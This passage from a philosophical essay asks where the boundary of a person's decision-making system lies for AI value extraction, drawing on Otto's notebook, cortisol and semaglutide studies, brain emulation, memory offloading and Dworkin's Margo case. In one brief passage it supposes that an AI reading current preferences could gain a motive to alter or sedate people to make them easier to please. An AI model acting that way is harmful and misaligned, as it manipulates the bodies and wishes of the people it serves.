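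The description still includes the extra step that Clark and Chalmers wanted to remove, Otto's belief that the address is in his notebook. It can state this once as a general rule, such as "Otto looks things up in his notebook and believes what he finds". If the rule takes 100 bits, it adds 100 bits for the whole year, not for each walk. On these numbers, the simplification Clark and Chalmers argued for would shorten the description by at most 100 bits.

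Even the apparent saving of 40,000 bits does not appear under Ku's criterion, because *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* requires compressing only the brain's transition function. That function specifies what Otto's brain would do if he read "53rd Street", "51st Street" or anything else, but not what he actually read or how often. The brain-only description therefore never includes the 60,000 bits for those inputs, and widening the boundary saves nothing.

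If we extend the procedure to the notebook, the result depends on how we treat the writing. If we treat it as a changeable state of the larger system, the transition function covers every possible page of writing, so the actual contents also add nothing to the description's length. We only have to add a short rule that words stay on the page until someone changes them. If we instead treat the writing as a fixed part of the system, like wiring, the description grows by 20,000 bits, with no reduction elsewhere to offset them.

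| Way of counting | Notebook outside | Notebook inside |
|---|---|---|
| Every look-up paid for in full if outside; contents stored once if inside | 60,000 bits | 20,000 bits |
| The same, with 9 bits per look-up to pick the entry if inside | 60,000 bits | About 33,400 bits |
| Contents stored once in either case, with 9 bits per look-up | About 33,400 bits | About 33,400 bits |
| Transition function only, writing treated as a state | 0 bits | A short rule about how notebooks behave |
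| Transition function only, writing treated as fixed | 0 bits | 20,000 bits, plus the short rule |

Ku's outline specifies a high *rate* of compression, which could push the boundary outwards for a bad reason. Suppose the brain's transition function takes 1,000,000 bits to write out in full and 500,000 after compression, a rate of 2 to 1. A notebook's transitions are highly repetitive, so they might take 200,000 bits in full and 1,000 after compression. The rate for the two together is 1,200,000 to 501,000, or about 2.4 to 1. The rate rises because most of what we added does nothing, so adding a brick in Otto's coat pocket would raise it in the same way.

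## Deciding about hormones and other bodily states

Changing Otto's hormone levels might change his choices, unlike taking the brick out of his coat pocket. Glands in many parts of the body release hormones into the blood, and some reach the brain, where they alter how brain cells work. If they also alter what a person wants, someone who reads values from a brain must decide whether the glands are part of the decision-making system and which hormone levels to assume.

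### The cortisol loop

Cortisol helps the body cope with stress. It makes a good test case because scientists know its path well and doctors can replace it with tablets. Suppose a woman learns that she has to give a speech in an hour. Going by the accounts in *Hypothesis on PTSD Pathophysiology* and *Recalibration of the stress response system over adult development*, her body responds like this:

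1. Several brain regions, including the amygdala, the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex, send signals to a group of cells in the hypothalamus, near the base of the brain.
2. These cells release a hormone called CRH, which small blood vessels carry to the pituitary gland just below.
3. The pituitary releases another hormone, ACTH, into the general bloodstream.
4. ACTH reaches the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, which make and release cortisol.
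5. The blood carries cortisol around the body and into the brain, where it binds to receptors.
6. Cortisol also makes the hypothalamus and the pituitary release less CRH and ACTH, so the cortisol level falls again.

These steps take very different amounts of time. The pituitary keeps a stock of ACTH, but the adrenal glands must make cortisol before releasing it, and *Modeling pulsativity in the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal hormonal axis* uses a 15-minute delay for this. Cortisol can restrain the pituitary within seconds. It also does so by changing gene activity, which takes between 15 minutes and two hours according to *Differentiation between genomic and non-genomic feedback controls yields an HPA axis model*. Even in a calm person, cortisol comes in pulses about an hour apart. It also follows a daily rhythm. According to *Cognitive Assessment in Adults With Adrenal Cortisol Insufficiency*,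 the level starts to rise at two or three in the morning, peaks on waking and is lowest in the first half of the night.

The brain has two main kinds of cortisol receptor, and one binds cortisol about ten times as readily as the other, as Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do stress hormones influence choice?* A standard formula gives the share of receptors that are occupied at a cortisol level c as

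c / (c + K),

where K is the level that occupies half of them. Let K be 1 for the readier kind and 10 for the other, in arbitrary units. At a resting level of 3, cortisol occupies 75 per cent of the readier receptors and 23 per cent of the others. At a peak of 30, it occupies 97 and 75 per cent. A rise in cortisol therefore acts mostly through the less ready receptors, and its effect is not proportional to its size.

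Organs also affect the brain through nerves, which carry signals much faster than hormones do. The vagus nerve runs to the brainstem from the heart, lungs and gut, and other fibres reach the brain through the spinal cord. The two systems overlap, because adrenaline from the adrenal glands stimulates fibres of the vagus nerve. These fibres end on brainstem cells that can trigger the release of noradrenaline in the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cortex. The woman's pounding heart can affect her brain through nerves almost at once, while cortisol's effects on her genes typically begin after about an hour, when she is starting her speech.

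### What hormones do to choices

Traders in the City of London had 68 per cent more cortisol than usual when prices became more volatile over eight days. Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues (2014), in *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences*, recreated this rise in volunteers to see whether it affected their willingness to take risks. Twenty-eight people took cortisol for eight days and a placebo for another eight days, in random order. Eight other people took a placebo in both periods. On the first and last day of each period, they all chose between lotteries that paid real money.

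After eight days of raised cortisol, the volunteers were more cautious. Imagine a coin toss that pays £100 for heads and nothing for tails. On the placebo, the average volunteer would have accepted a certain £25 in place of the toss, and on cortisol only £14. These sums follow from a simple utility function in which x pounds are worth x^r, with a smaller r for a more cautious person. A certain sum s is as good as the toss when s^r = ½ × 100^r, so that

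s = 100 × (½)^(1/r).

Kandasamy and colleagues estimated r at 0.50 on the placebo and 0.35 on cortisol, which gives £25 and about £14. The fall in r is about as large as the typical difference between two people. But a single dose had no significant effect on the volunteers' caution, even though it more than tripled the cortisol in their saliva.

The study was small, and other results suggest the opposite. Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets*, reported that people took more risks after being given cortisol. In *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time‐dependent manner*, people were less cautious soon after a stressful experience but not later. Sarmiento and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that used drugs to alter stress hormones and concluded that cortisol probably affects risky choices in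 a way that depends on timing. They found no effect on how heavily people weigh losses against gains.

The evidence on testosterone shows why small studies call for caution. Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, gave 500 men a testosterone gel and another 500 a placebo. The gel typically raises testosterone in the blood by 60 to 80 per cent. The men then played games that measured generosity, trust, competitiveness and attitudes to risk. Earlier studies, mostly with far fewer people, had suggested nine effects, but the trial found none of them. For instance, when the men could share $10 with a stranger, those on testosterone gave an average of 4 cents less than those on placebo, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 30 cents less to 22 cents more. The trial was large enough to have a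 good chance of detecting even fairly small effects, but it did not test women or the effects of months of raised testosterone.

A smaller trial from the same year, *Testosterone Administration Induces a Red Shift in Democrats* (Alogaily, Zahedzadeh and colleagues, 2025), had a more striking result. It gave testosterone or a placebo to 136 men. Weakly committed Democrats who received testosterone felt 45 per cent warmer towards Republican presidential candidates, but committed Democrats and all Republicans were unaffected. An effect in one subgroup of a small trial could easily be due to chance, so it isn't a good reason to change where we draw the boundary of a person.

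A hormone might change what people expect as well as what they want. *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking* reports that both hormones led to riskier investments in an experiment, but only testosterone made people more optimistic about prices. For value extraction, expecting prices to rise is very different from not minding losing money. Kandasamy and colleagues reduced this problem by showing their volunteers the odds. Even so, men on cortisol gave small probabilities more weight and large ones less, so some of the change in their choices may not have come from how they valued money.

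### Semaglutide and the desire for alcohol

The gut releases a hormone called GLP-1, which helps to regulate appetite, and the brain makes some of its own. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, acts on the same receptors. Many people who took it for their weight said they had lost interest in alcohol. Gray (2026) describes a survey of 2,009 American adults in *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit*. Nearly half of those who drank when they started a GLP-1 drug said they cut back within three months. People starting treatment may cut back for other reasons, so randomised trials are more informative.

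Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, studied 108 people in Copenhagen who had obesity and wanted help with their drinking. All were offered talking therapy. Half also received weekly semaglutide for 26 weeks, and the other half received a placebo. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26 with the placebo. After adjusting for how much people drank at the start, the difference was 13.7 points, a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d of 0.57). Craving scores, on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with the drug and 6.1 without it.

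Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, tested low doses on 48 people who were not trying to drink less. After about two months, those on semaglutide drank less when the researchers offered them their favourite drink in a laboratory, although only 25 people had complete data for this comparison. The semaglutide group also reported less craving from week to week. They drank on as many days as before, but had fewer drinks on those days.

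Semaglutide may reduce drinking by weakening the desire for alcohol, by causing nausea, or by both in proportions that vary from person to person. Of the Copenhagen patients on the drug, 57 per cent felt nauseous at some point, against 7 per cent on the placebo. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, point out that nausea could reduce drinking without changing whatever sustains the disorder. A man who wants wine as much as ever but expects it to make him sick is responding to a new input, whereas if he no longer wants it, the drug has changed a setting. The lower craving scores suggest a changed setting, as does an earlier brain-scanning study in which a similar drug weakened the response of reward areas to pictures of alcohol. However, Singh and Das note that in a recent trial of semaglutide tablets, the drug did not significantly reduce the craving that alcohol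 cues set off in a laboratory.

### Rats that came to want salt

A change in the body can also change a desire before the animal has any chance to learn. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, trained about a dozen rats in a cage with three metal levers. When one lever slid out of the wall, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Sugar water followed the second lever, and nothing followed the third. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever and shrank away from the salt lever.

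One night, the researchers injected the rats with a hormone and a diuretic that together mimic a severe shortage of salt. None of the rats had ever been short of salt. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water, and the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Once their salt levels had recovered, the rats lost much of their interest in the salt lever.

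The rats had only ever found the salty water disgusting, so they can't have been acting on a memory of it being good. They had learned what the lever predicted, and their brains apparently used that knowledge and the state of their bodies to work out the water's value afresh. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a matching change in rats' dopamine cells, whose activity dropped when a normal rat tasted salt and rose sharply when a salt-depleted rat did.

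A simple rule can produce this reversal. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses a model in which reward depends on how far the body is from its ideal state. In a basic version, if D is the distance from the ideal,

reward = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose the ideal salt level is 10 and a mouthful of salt water adds 2. For a rat at 6, its distance from the ideal falls from 4 to 2, so the reward is +2. For a rat at 10, the distance rises from 0 to 2, so the reward is −2. The same rule gives opposite rewards because the rats start at different salt levels.

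If we observe the rat only when it is low in salt and leave out its salt level, we will conclude that it has a general liking for the salt lever. If we include the level, we can describe its behavior on both days with one stable preference. Many human wants are like this. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that food is more rewarding when people are hungry, and warmth when they are cold. A person who wants food less after lunch has not changed their values. It is less clear that a trader's caution or a drinker's craving reflects any stable preference of this kind.

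### Gut feelings

Besides changing desires chemically, the body also takes part in individual decisions, according to the neurologist Antonio Damasio. His somatic marker hypothesis holds that people judge options partly by their bodies' reactions, such as a faster heartbeat or sweating hands. If a woman's stomach tightens when she thinks of accepting a job, her brain may use the feeling as a sign that the job is a bad choice. If the hypothesis is right, her heart and stomach look more like components of her decision-making system.

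Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues tested the idea with a card game now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 per card but impose fines, so that a player loses $250 over ten cards. The other two pay only $50 per card, but the fines are smaller and a player gains $250 over ten cards. Most people gradually move to the better decks. They also begin to sweat slightly before they reach for a bad one, and the researchers reported that this happened before the players could explain what was wrong with it. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, did not sweat in advance and kept choosing the bad decks.

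These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that the sweating helped anyone choose. The brain might work out which decks are bad and then produce both the choice and the sweat. Tiago Maia and James McClelland later questioned players in more detail and found that the players usually knew which decks were better by the time they began to favour them. This leaves less for an unconscious bodily signal to explain.

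Patients whose brains receive little information from their bodies provide a more direct test. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate, so the body barely reacts to excitement or fear. These patients are not impaired on the Iowa task in the way brain-damaged patients are. N. T. North and R. E. O'Carroll found that people with damage high in the spinal cord, which cuts the brain off from much of the body, also played as well as others.

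Damasio has two replies. The vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord, so people with spinal injuries still receive some signals from their organs. And the brain can imitate a bodily reaction without producing it, through what he calls an "as-if" loop. Both may be true, but the second greatly weakens the case for including the body. If a brain can decide well by imitating a racing heart, the heart is not doing part of the deciding. One could still argue that these patients learned to decide when their bodies worked normally, and that their brains could not have learned to imitate reactions their bodies had never had. In that case, the body would have helped form the decision-making system but would not be part of it now.

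Drug studies give similar results. Sarmiento and colleagues found that drugs that stimulate the adrenaline and noradrenaline system had no effect on people's caution, patience or the weight they give to losses. Propranolol, which blocks some of this system's receptors and slows the heart, may make people slightly less sensitive to losses. But the brain has these receptors too, so the effect need not come from the heart.

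### The gland and the level

In Addison's disease, the immune system usually destroys the adrenal glands. Patients survive by taking hydrocortisone, the pharmaceutical form of cortisol, along with other hormones. Few people would say that such a patient has lost part of their mind and that the tablets are a substitute for it.

Whether the adrenal glands are part of the mind depends on what a replacement for them has to do. The mere fact that they can be replaced doesn't put them outside the mind, because an implant might one day replace a damaged part of the brain, and that part would still have been a component. But an implant for memory would have to respond to what the person was trying to remember, whereas a replacement for the adrenal glands can run for weeks on a timetable.

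In *Ultradian hydrocortisone replacement alters neuronal processing, emotional ambiguity, affect and fatigue*, Russell, Kalafatakis and colleagues (2023) tested two such timetables in 22 people whose adrenal glands did not work, 20 of whom completed both treatments. Each person took their usual daily dose as tablets for six weeks, and for another six weeks received the same dose from a pump that imitated the natural pulses. Dummy tablets and a dummy pump kept participants from knowing which treatment they were getting. The pump made no difference to how well they recognised emotions in faces, the main outcome. But participants reported better mood and less fatigue with the pump, and brain scans of 13 women showed different responses to emotional faces. The trial was small and measured many things, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

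If they are real, the timing of cortisol matters as well as the total amount. But the pump was programmed in advance and received no signal from the patient's brain. It supplied cortisol, and the patients went on making their own decisions. This is good evidence for treating the cortisol level as a setting and the gland that maintains it as outside the boundary. The pituitary's part in the loop can also be placed outside, since people whose pituitary fails to produce ACTH also take hydrocortisone.

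A defender of the whole loop can object that a timetable stops cortisol from responding to events. In a healthy woman, the prospect of a speech raises her cortisol, which may affect whether she cancels. Because deciding and cortisol affect each other, the loop passes Craver's test of mutual manipulability. The patients in the trial also had to take extra hydrocortisone when they fell ill, which healthy glands would have supplied automatically. But the brain judges how threatening the speech is, and the gland only converts that judgement, carried by ACTH, into an amount of cortisol. The null result for a single dose in the study by Kandasamy and colleagues also suggests that a short burst of cortisol has little effect on the choice being made at the time, at least when the choice is about money.

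Treating the hormone level as an input would be less accurate, because an input such as a fare or a weather forecast affects a person's choice through their beliefs and preferences, while cortisol can change the preferences themselves. People who take cortisol in experiments often don't feel any stress. Other bodily states act as inputs when a person notices them, and one event in the body can play several roles, as the table shows.

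| Bodily state or part | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cortisol receptors in the brain | Component | They are part of the cells that do the deciding |
| Cortisol level in the blood | Setting | It alters how those cells respond |
| Adrenal gland | Outside; it maintains a setting | A programmed pump can take over its work |
| A racing heart that a man notices and takes as a sign of fear | Input | He draws a conclusion from it |
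| The expectation of nausea after wine | Belief within the algorithm, based on past inputs | It gives him a reason not to drink |
| A blood test that shows high cortisol before a family visit | Evidence of values | It suggests to an observer that he cares how the visit goes |

### What a vat would have to supply

The philosopher Evan Thompson and the neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli oppose separating the brain from the body in this way. They consider the thought experiment of a brain kept alive in a vat and ask what the vat would have to do. It would need to deliver oxygen, sugar and hormones, and adjust the supply as the brain's activity changed. It would also have to respond to the brain's outgoing signals with suitable incoming ones, so that an attempt to raise an arm produced the feeling of an arm going up. They conclude that such a vat would be a substitute body, so the thought experiment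 doesn't show that a brain alone is enough for a mind.

Their argument is about conscious experience, but it applies equally to decisions. It is a good reason to doubt that the brain is like a computer that needs only power and data. Much of what the brain does is regulate the body, and its activity would soon change or stop if the body did not respond.

However, a list of what a brain needs doesn't tell us which of those things do part of the deciding. Otto also needs his heart and the lamp he reads by. Thompson and Cosmelli would answer that we can draw this distinction only if we can describe what the brain does without describing the body, and they doubt that we can. For value extraction, an investigator can do this by describing how the brain would respond to every possible supply of blood, hormones and nerve signals. The description includes what crosses the brain's boundary, but it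 doesn't need to include whether a gland, a pump or a vat produces it.

The embodied view still has some merit, because this description can't be used on its own to find a person's values. It covers a brain with no cortisol and a brain with a hundred times the normal amount. Someone still has to choose which condition to use, and the obvious way is to look at the person's body.

### Which bodily state to read

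Let h be a person's bodily state, including all hormone levels, and let U_h be the preferences an investigator would find in that state. If U_h were the same for every h, the choice of state wouldn't matter. The evidence suggests that it sometimes does, so the investigator needs a rule for choosing the state.

The simplest rule is to read the person's preferences in whatever state they are in now, so that nobody has to decide what is normal. But this makes a lasting judgement depend on when the AI happens to read them. An AI that read a trader's preferences during a crisis might protect his savings far too cautiously for the next thirty years. The rule also gives an AI a motive to alter people's bodies before it reads their preferences, because a sedated person may be easier to please. Kosoy's proposal avoids this danger by counting only the person as they were before the AI affected them,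 but the result still depends on the state they happened to be in at that time.

People can partly correct for their current state, since a man who has just eaten still wants dinner tomorrow. An investigator could therefore look for plans that cover other states, such as "give me salt when I am short of it". But people's current state also affects the plans they make. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week, and those who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick an unhealthy one.

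Averaging over the person's normal range would make a single bad day less important. There are two ways to do this, and they give different results. One is to set every hormone to its average level and read the preferences once. If a man spends half his time at a cortisol level of 3 and half at 30, cortisol occupies 23 per cent of the less ready receptors in the first state and 75 per cent in the second, an average of 49 per cent. But at his average level of 16.5, it would occupy 62 per cent, and his brain might never spend any length of time in that condition. A steady level would also remove the hourly pulses. In *Glucocorticoid ultradian rhythmicity differentially regulates mood and resting state networks*, researchers suppressed the natural cortisol of 15 healthy volunteers and replaced it in three different rhythms. The rhythm affected the volunteers' mood, morning energy and the connections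 between brain regions.

The other way is to measure the preferences in many states and average the results. That requires a common scale, because utility functions from different states don't come in the same units. Suppose the average volunteer in the cortisol study has r = 0.50 half the time and r = 0.35 the other half, and we want to find the certain sum that is worth as much as the coin toss for £100. If we scale both functions so that £100 is worth 1, their average gives about £19. Adding the unscaled functions gives about £21 if we count the money in pounds, and nearly £23 if we count it in pence. Economists face the same problem when they add up the utilities of different people.

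An average also includes states the person would rather not be in. Many of the Copenhagen patients craved alcohol for much of their normal lives, and an average over those lives would fully count the craving, even though the patients had asked for help to drink less. This suggests taking a person's preferences from the state they endorse, which for these patients might be the one semaglutide produced. On Ku's definition, the drug-induced change need not be a distortion, because it could meet the patients' own standards for what to want.

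The trial by Hendershot and colleagues illustrates why those standards matter. The drug reduced craving there too, but the participants had not been trying to drink less. Some may have welcomed the change, and others may have enjoyed drinking and seen nothing wrong with it. An investigator who treated the lower craving as the participants' true preference would be relying on a personal view of alcohol.

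People are always in some bodily state when they choose which state to be judged in, and that state can affect their choice. Let E(h) be the state that a person would choose to be judged in if asked while in state h. An investigator could look for a state that the person would choose while in it, so that E(h) = h, but there may be several such states or none. A party guest might have two, if he prefers his sober judgement when sober and his drunken judgement when drunk. An anxious woman might have none, if she would choose to be calm when anxious but, when calm, would think herself complacent and choose a different state.

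Ku's own procedure does not pick a single bodily state. The continuations it simulates would presumably include good and bad days, illnesses and courses of medication, and those that best met the person's own standards would count for more. This combines averaging with endorsement, and it has the problems of both in a weaker form. The simulations have to start from some bodily state, and the standards used to judge them come from a brain in that state.

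Endorsement is the best of the three rules when the person's standards agree across the states they ordinarily pass through. If a heavy drinker says he wants to drink less whether he is asked in the morning, at work or even in the pub, his answer is fairly clear. If he wants this only when hungover, his standards conflict, and the investigator should record the conflict rather than let the time of the reading settle it. The choice of state may also matter less than it seems, since large, careful studies have so far found modest effects or none, but none of them has tested whether hormones change what people care about most, such as their families or their principles.

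### A body for an emulated brain

Anyone building a brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to behave like a particular person's brain, would have to make these choices. Ku has remarked that emulations would probably suffice in place of a perfect causal model of the brain, but an emulation has no glands, so a programmer must supply its hormone levels.

How good the body model has to be depends on what one wants to do. To find out how a brain responds to a given cortisol level, it is enough to set the level and watch. No adrenal gland is needed. To simulate how the person might go on from here, as Ku's later step requires, the level must change when the person meets a threat, falls asleep or becomes ill, and the body has to react to what the brain does. A crude model of the cortisol loop might look like this, with p for ACTH, c for cortisol and d for the signal from the brain:

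dp/dt = d × g(c) − p/τ₁,
dc/dt = k × p(t − 15 minutes) − c/τ₂.

The function g gets smaller as cortisol rises, which represents cortisol's restraint on the pituitary. The constants τ₁ and τ₂ set how fast the two hormones disappear from the blood, and k sets how much cortisol the adrenal glands make. Researchers disagree on the details of even this well-studied loop. *Hypothesis on PTSD Pathophysiology* reports that the hourly pulses may come from the delay in the loop, whereas *Modeling pulsativity in the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal hormonal axis* assumes that they start in the pituitary. A usable simulated body would need similar models for insulin, sex hormones, GLP-1 and many others, along with heartbeat, breathing, temperature and the nerves that carry signals from the organs.

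The emulated brain itself would also need more than a map of its wiring. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 nerve cells, and biologists have known nearly all the connections between them since the 1980s. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues at Princeton reported switching on individual cells with light and recording how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. The wiring diagram predicted the responses poorly, partly because some cells influence others without a direct connection, by releasing chemicals that drift to them. The team confirmed this by showing that some of the signals disappeared in mutant worms that release far less of these chemicals.

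Human brains also use many chemicals of this kind, so a scan that recorded every connection but not the receptors would leave out part of how the brain works. Unlike cortisol from the adrenal glands, these chemicals come from brain cells and can carry signals between particular cells. A preset pump could not replace them, so they are much better candidates for components than for settings. A boundary around the brain therefore includes its chemistry as well as its wiring, even if the glands stay outside.

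## Deciding about notes, devices and AI assistants

Unlike an adrenal gland, which a preset pump can replace, a diary has no preset replacement. Its owner relies on what she has written there, so a diary filled in beforehand by a stranger would be useless to her. To decide whether a store such as a diary is a component of the decision-making system, an input to it or only evidence of values, we need to know what people record there and what they keep in their heads.

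### When people write things down

Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022) report in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* that 50 to 70 per cent of everyday memory failures involve forgetting to do something one meant to do. People guard against these lapses by leaving themselves cues, such as a phone alert or a parcel by the front door.

Sam Gilbert studied a simple version of this choice with a computer task. Participants drag ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but an instruction at the start might tell them to drag number 3 to the top instead. They can remember this, or move the 3 next to the top edge straight away so that its position reminds them later. People set more reminders when they had three instructions to remember instead of one, and when arithmetic questions interrupted them. They also did worse from memory alone in those conditions, so they were using reminders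 when their memory was most likely to fail.

They also offload more than they should. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, paid participants 10 points for each instruction they carried out from memory and between 2 and 9 points for each one they carried out with a reminder. Someone who only wants points should be indifferent between the two when a reminder pays

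10 × (accuracy from memory) / (accuracy with reminders).

Participants without special training scored 65 per cent from memory and 97 per cent with reminders, which puts the indifference point at about 6.7 points, but they were willing to use reminders for about 5.1 points.

These people may have used reminders too often partly because they disliked the effort of remembering, as earlier experiments suggest people do. But they also underestimated their memories, predicting a score of 47 per cent. The excess use of reminders was about half as large in another group, who predicted their scores in five practice rounds and then learned their actual scores. An observer who assumed that people were choosing well would miss the effect of this underestimate and conclude only that they cared about something besides points. We therefore can't tell how much someone values a store, or what they want from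 it, just by watching how often they use it.

People also make such choices when only a fraction of a second is at stake. Wayne Gray and his colleagues had people copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. A cover hid the pattern, and removing the cover took anything from a key press to a mouse movement followed by a one-second wait. When uncovering the pattern took longer, people looked less often and memorised more blocks each time. In another experiment, Gray and Wai-Tat Fu had people program a simulated video recorder. Many relied on their imperfect memory of the programme times, and made more mistakes, because looking at the correct times took slightly longer.

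Gray proposes that the brain selects between memory and looking by the time each takes, with no special preference for either. Suppose recalling a colour takes 500 milliseconds and a glance takes 300. A person will glance, but a cover that adds 400 milliseconds to each glance will make memory the quicker choice. Clark has used these findings to support the extended mind, since the brain seems to draw on information in the same way whether it is inside or outside the head. But a commuter checking the time will look at her watch or the station clock, whichever is easier to see, and the station clock does not become part of her mind. The brain's lack of preference between sources is therefore compatible with treating all the information as input.

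### What stays in the head

An investigator has reason to look at people's notes, because people don't keep a copy in memory of everything they write down. The best-known evidence for this is the "Google effect", which Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported in 2011 after four experiments. In one, people typed trivia into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save it later recalled less of it than those who believed the computer would erase it. In another, people took longer to name the print colour of computer-related words after hard questions, which suggests that the questions made them think of computers.

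A large project to replicate social science experiments failed to reproduce the colour-naming result in 2018. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions* (2020) reported another attempt, which found no conclusive evidence of the effect. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite the 2011 paper only as the origin of the idea because parts of it have failed to replicate so often. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled later studies and found a stronger effect on phones than on computers, and a weaker one in people who already knew more. But they also counted outcomes such as mental effort and self-esteem, so their analysis is only indirect evidence that people forget what they save.

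Experiments that promise people an external store and then take it away provide better evidence. In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) gave 320 students a long series of letter strings and asked whether each was a word. The students also had to remember a few pairs, such as DUNE and MANOR. If DUNE appeared, they had to press the space bar and type MANOR. In the first round, two groups had the pairs on screen as reminders when they needed them, while a third group never had reminders. Before the second round, one of the first two groups was told that the reminders would certainly appear again, and the other was told there was a 50 per cent chance.

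While the students waited for the words to come up, the researchers sometimes asked what they were thinking about. Students who were sure they would get a reminder said they were thinking about the pairs roughly 15 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 40 per cent for those who expected none. Half the students then got no reminders, regardless of what they had been told.

| What students expected | Correct when reminders appeared | Correct when they did not |
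|---|---|---|
| A certain reminder | 76% | 15% |
| A 50 per cent chance of one | 75% | 21% |
| No reminder | (never shown) | 24–29% |

Students who trusted the reminder did worse without it than students who had never expected one. They seem to have let the reminder replace their own memory of the pairs. People may need some experience with a reliable reminder before this happens, because an earlier study by the same group found no drop in how often people thought about the task when they had reminders in only one round.

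*Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports a similar trade-off in a pattern-copying task. People who looked back more often at the pattern worked faster but remembered less of it. When people did not expect a memory test, forcing them to rely on the screen as much as possible made them remember less, so looking back was at least part of the cause.

### Preferences that only the paper holds

The students who forgot DUNE and MANOR still meant to follow whatever pairs the screen showed them. Similarly, suppose a man writes "cardamom" on a shopping list because he plans to bake for his sister, and by the time he reaches the shop he has forgotten both the word and the reason. An investigator who draws the boundary around his brain will still find a wish to buy what is on the list, and an AI that serves him can read the list to learn what would satisfy that wish. The list is an input, and leaving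 it outside the boundary loses nothing as long as the AI can still read it.

A diary can contain a preference that its owner has forgotten writing down. Suppose a woman lends her brother Tom money, regrets it, writes "Never lend Tom money again" and forgets that she wrote it. If she rereads her diary every month, the page is like the sheet of principles that another woman consults. It may hold one of her standards if she follows it without question, but it is only an input to her decision if she wonders whether she was too hard on Tom. If the diary stays unopened in the attic, nothing she does depends on it, and it is only evidence of what she once valued.

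An investigator who finds the diary in the attic must decide whether the woman changed her mind when she forgot her resolution. Ku would count simple forgetting as a distortion, but she may have stopped thinking about the loan because she forgave her brother. The obvious solution is to show her the page and ask, but this won't work if she can no longer understand the question.

### Margo's directive

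An advance directive is a document in which people state what medical treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real 54-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. She enjoyed mystery novels, although she seemed to jump around in them at random, and she painted much the same picture every day. Dworkin asks us to imagine that, while still healthy, she had signed an advance directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

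Dworkin thinks the doctors should respect the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes one's whole life good. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, but she formed one earlier, and a long period of dementia may be what she thought would spoil it. For Dworkin, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character. Margo has lost that ability, so he thinks the last decision she made while she had it still stands.

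Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied that healthy people know little about what living with dementia will be like. Patients who can still make decisions may learn more and change their minds, but Margo can't revise her document. Dresser also doubts that most people care about the overall shape of their lives as much as Dworkin supposes. On some theories of personal identity, Margo's psychology may have changed so much that the document's author is a different person, with no right to decide for her. Dresser thinks the doctors should look mainly at how Margo's life is going now.

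The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues, contrary to an assumption common in this debate, that patients who can't manage their lives can still value things. In her account, valuing something involves more than wanting it. A person who values her garden thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her sense of her own worth may depend on it. Valuing something takes much less memory than planning a life. One of Jaworska's examples is a former academic with fairly advanced Alzheimer's who was proud of helping a psychologist with research and thought it more worthwhile than the activities at his day centre. Such patients may need others to work out how to act on their values, but they still hold those values themselves.

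The extended mind thesis doesn't support Dworkin. Margo never consults her directive and has probably forgotten it, so the directive fails Clark and Chalmers's conditions for being part of her present mind. If a nurse read it to her every morning and she agreed each time, it would come closer to meeting them. But her agreement would count for very little if she would have agreed just as readily to the opposite.

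The directive is evidence of what Margo used to value, and her doctors also receive it as an instruction. Whether they should obey it depends on whether the earlier or the present Margo counts. Drawing the system's boundary around her brain does not settle that, because that brain was once healthy and is now damaged. Ku's procedure would require the same choice. If it started from the healthy brain, it would treat most of the changes dementia made to her values as distortions. If it started from the present brain, it might find none of the standards by which she once judged a life with dementia to be bad.

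Jaworska's criterion, whether a patient still values things or has only passing wants, is the most useful one here because an investigator can apply it to the patient. An old document is a poor reason to override something the patient still values. There is more reason to follow the document if she has only passing wants, though her present enjoyment still matters.

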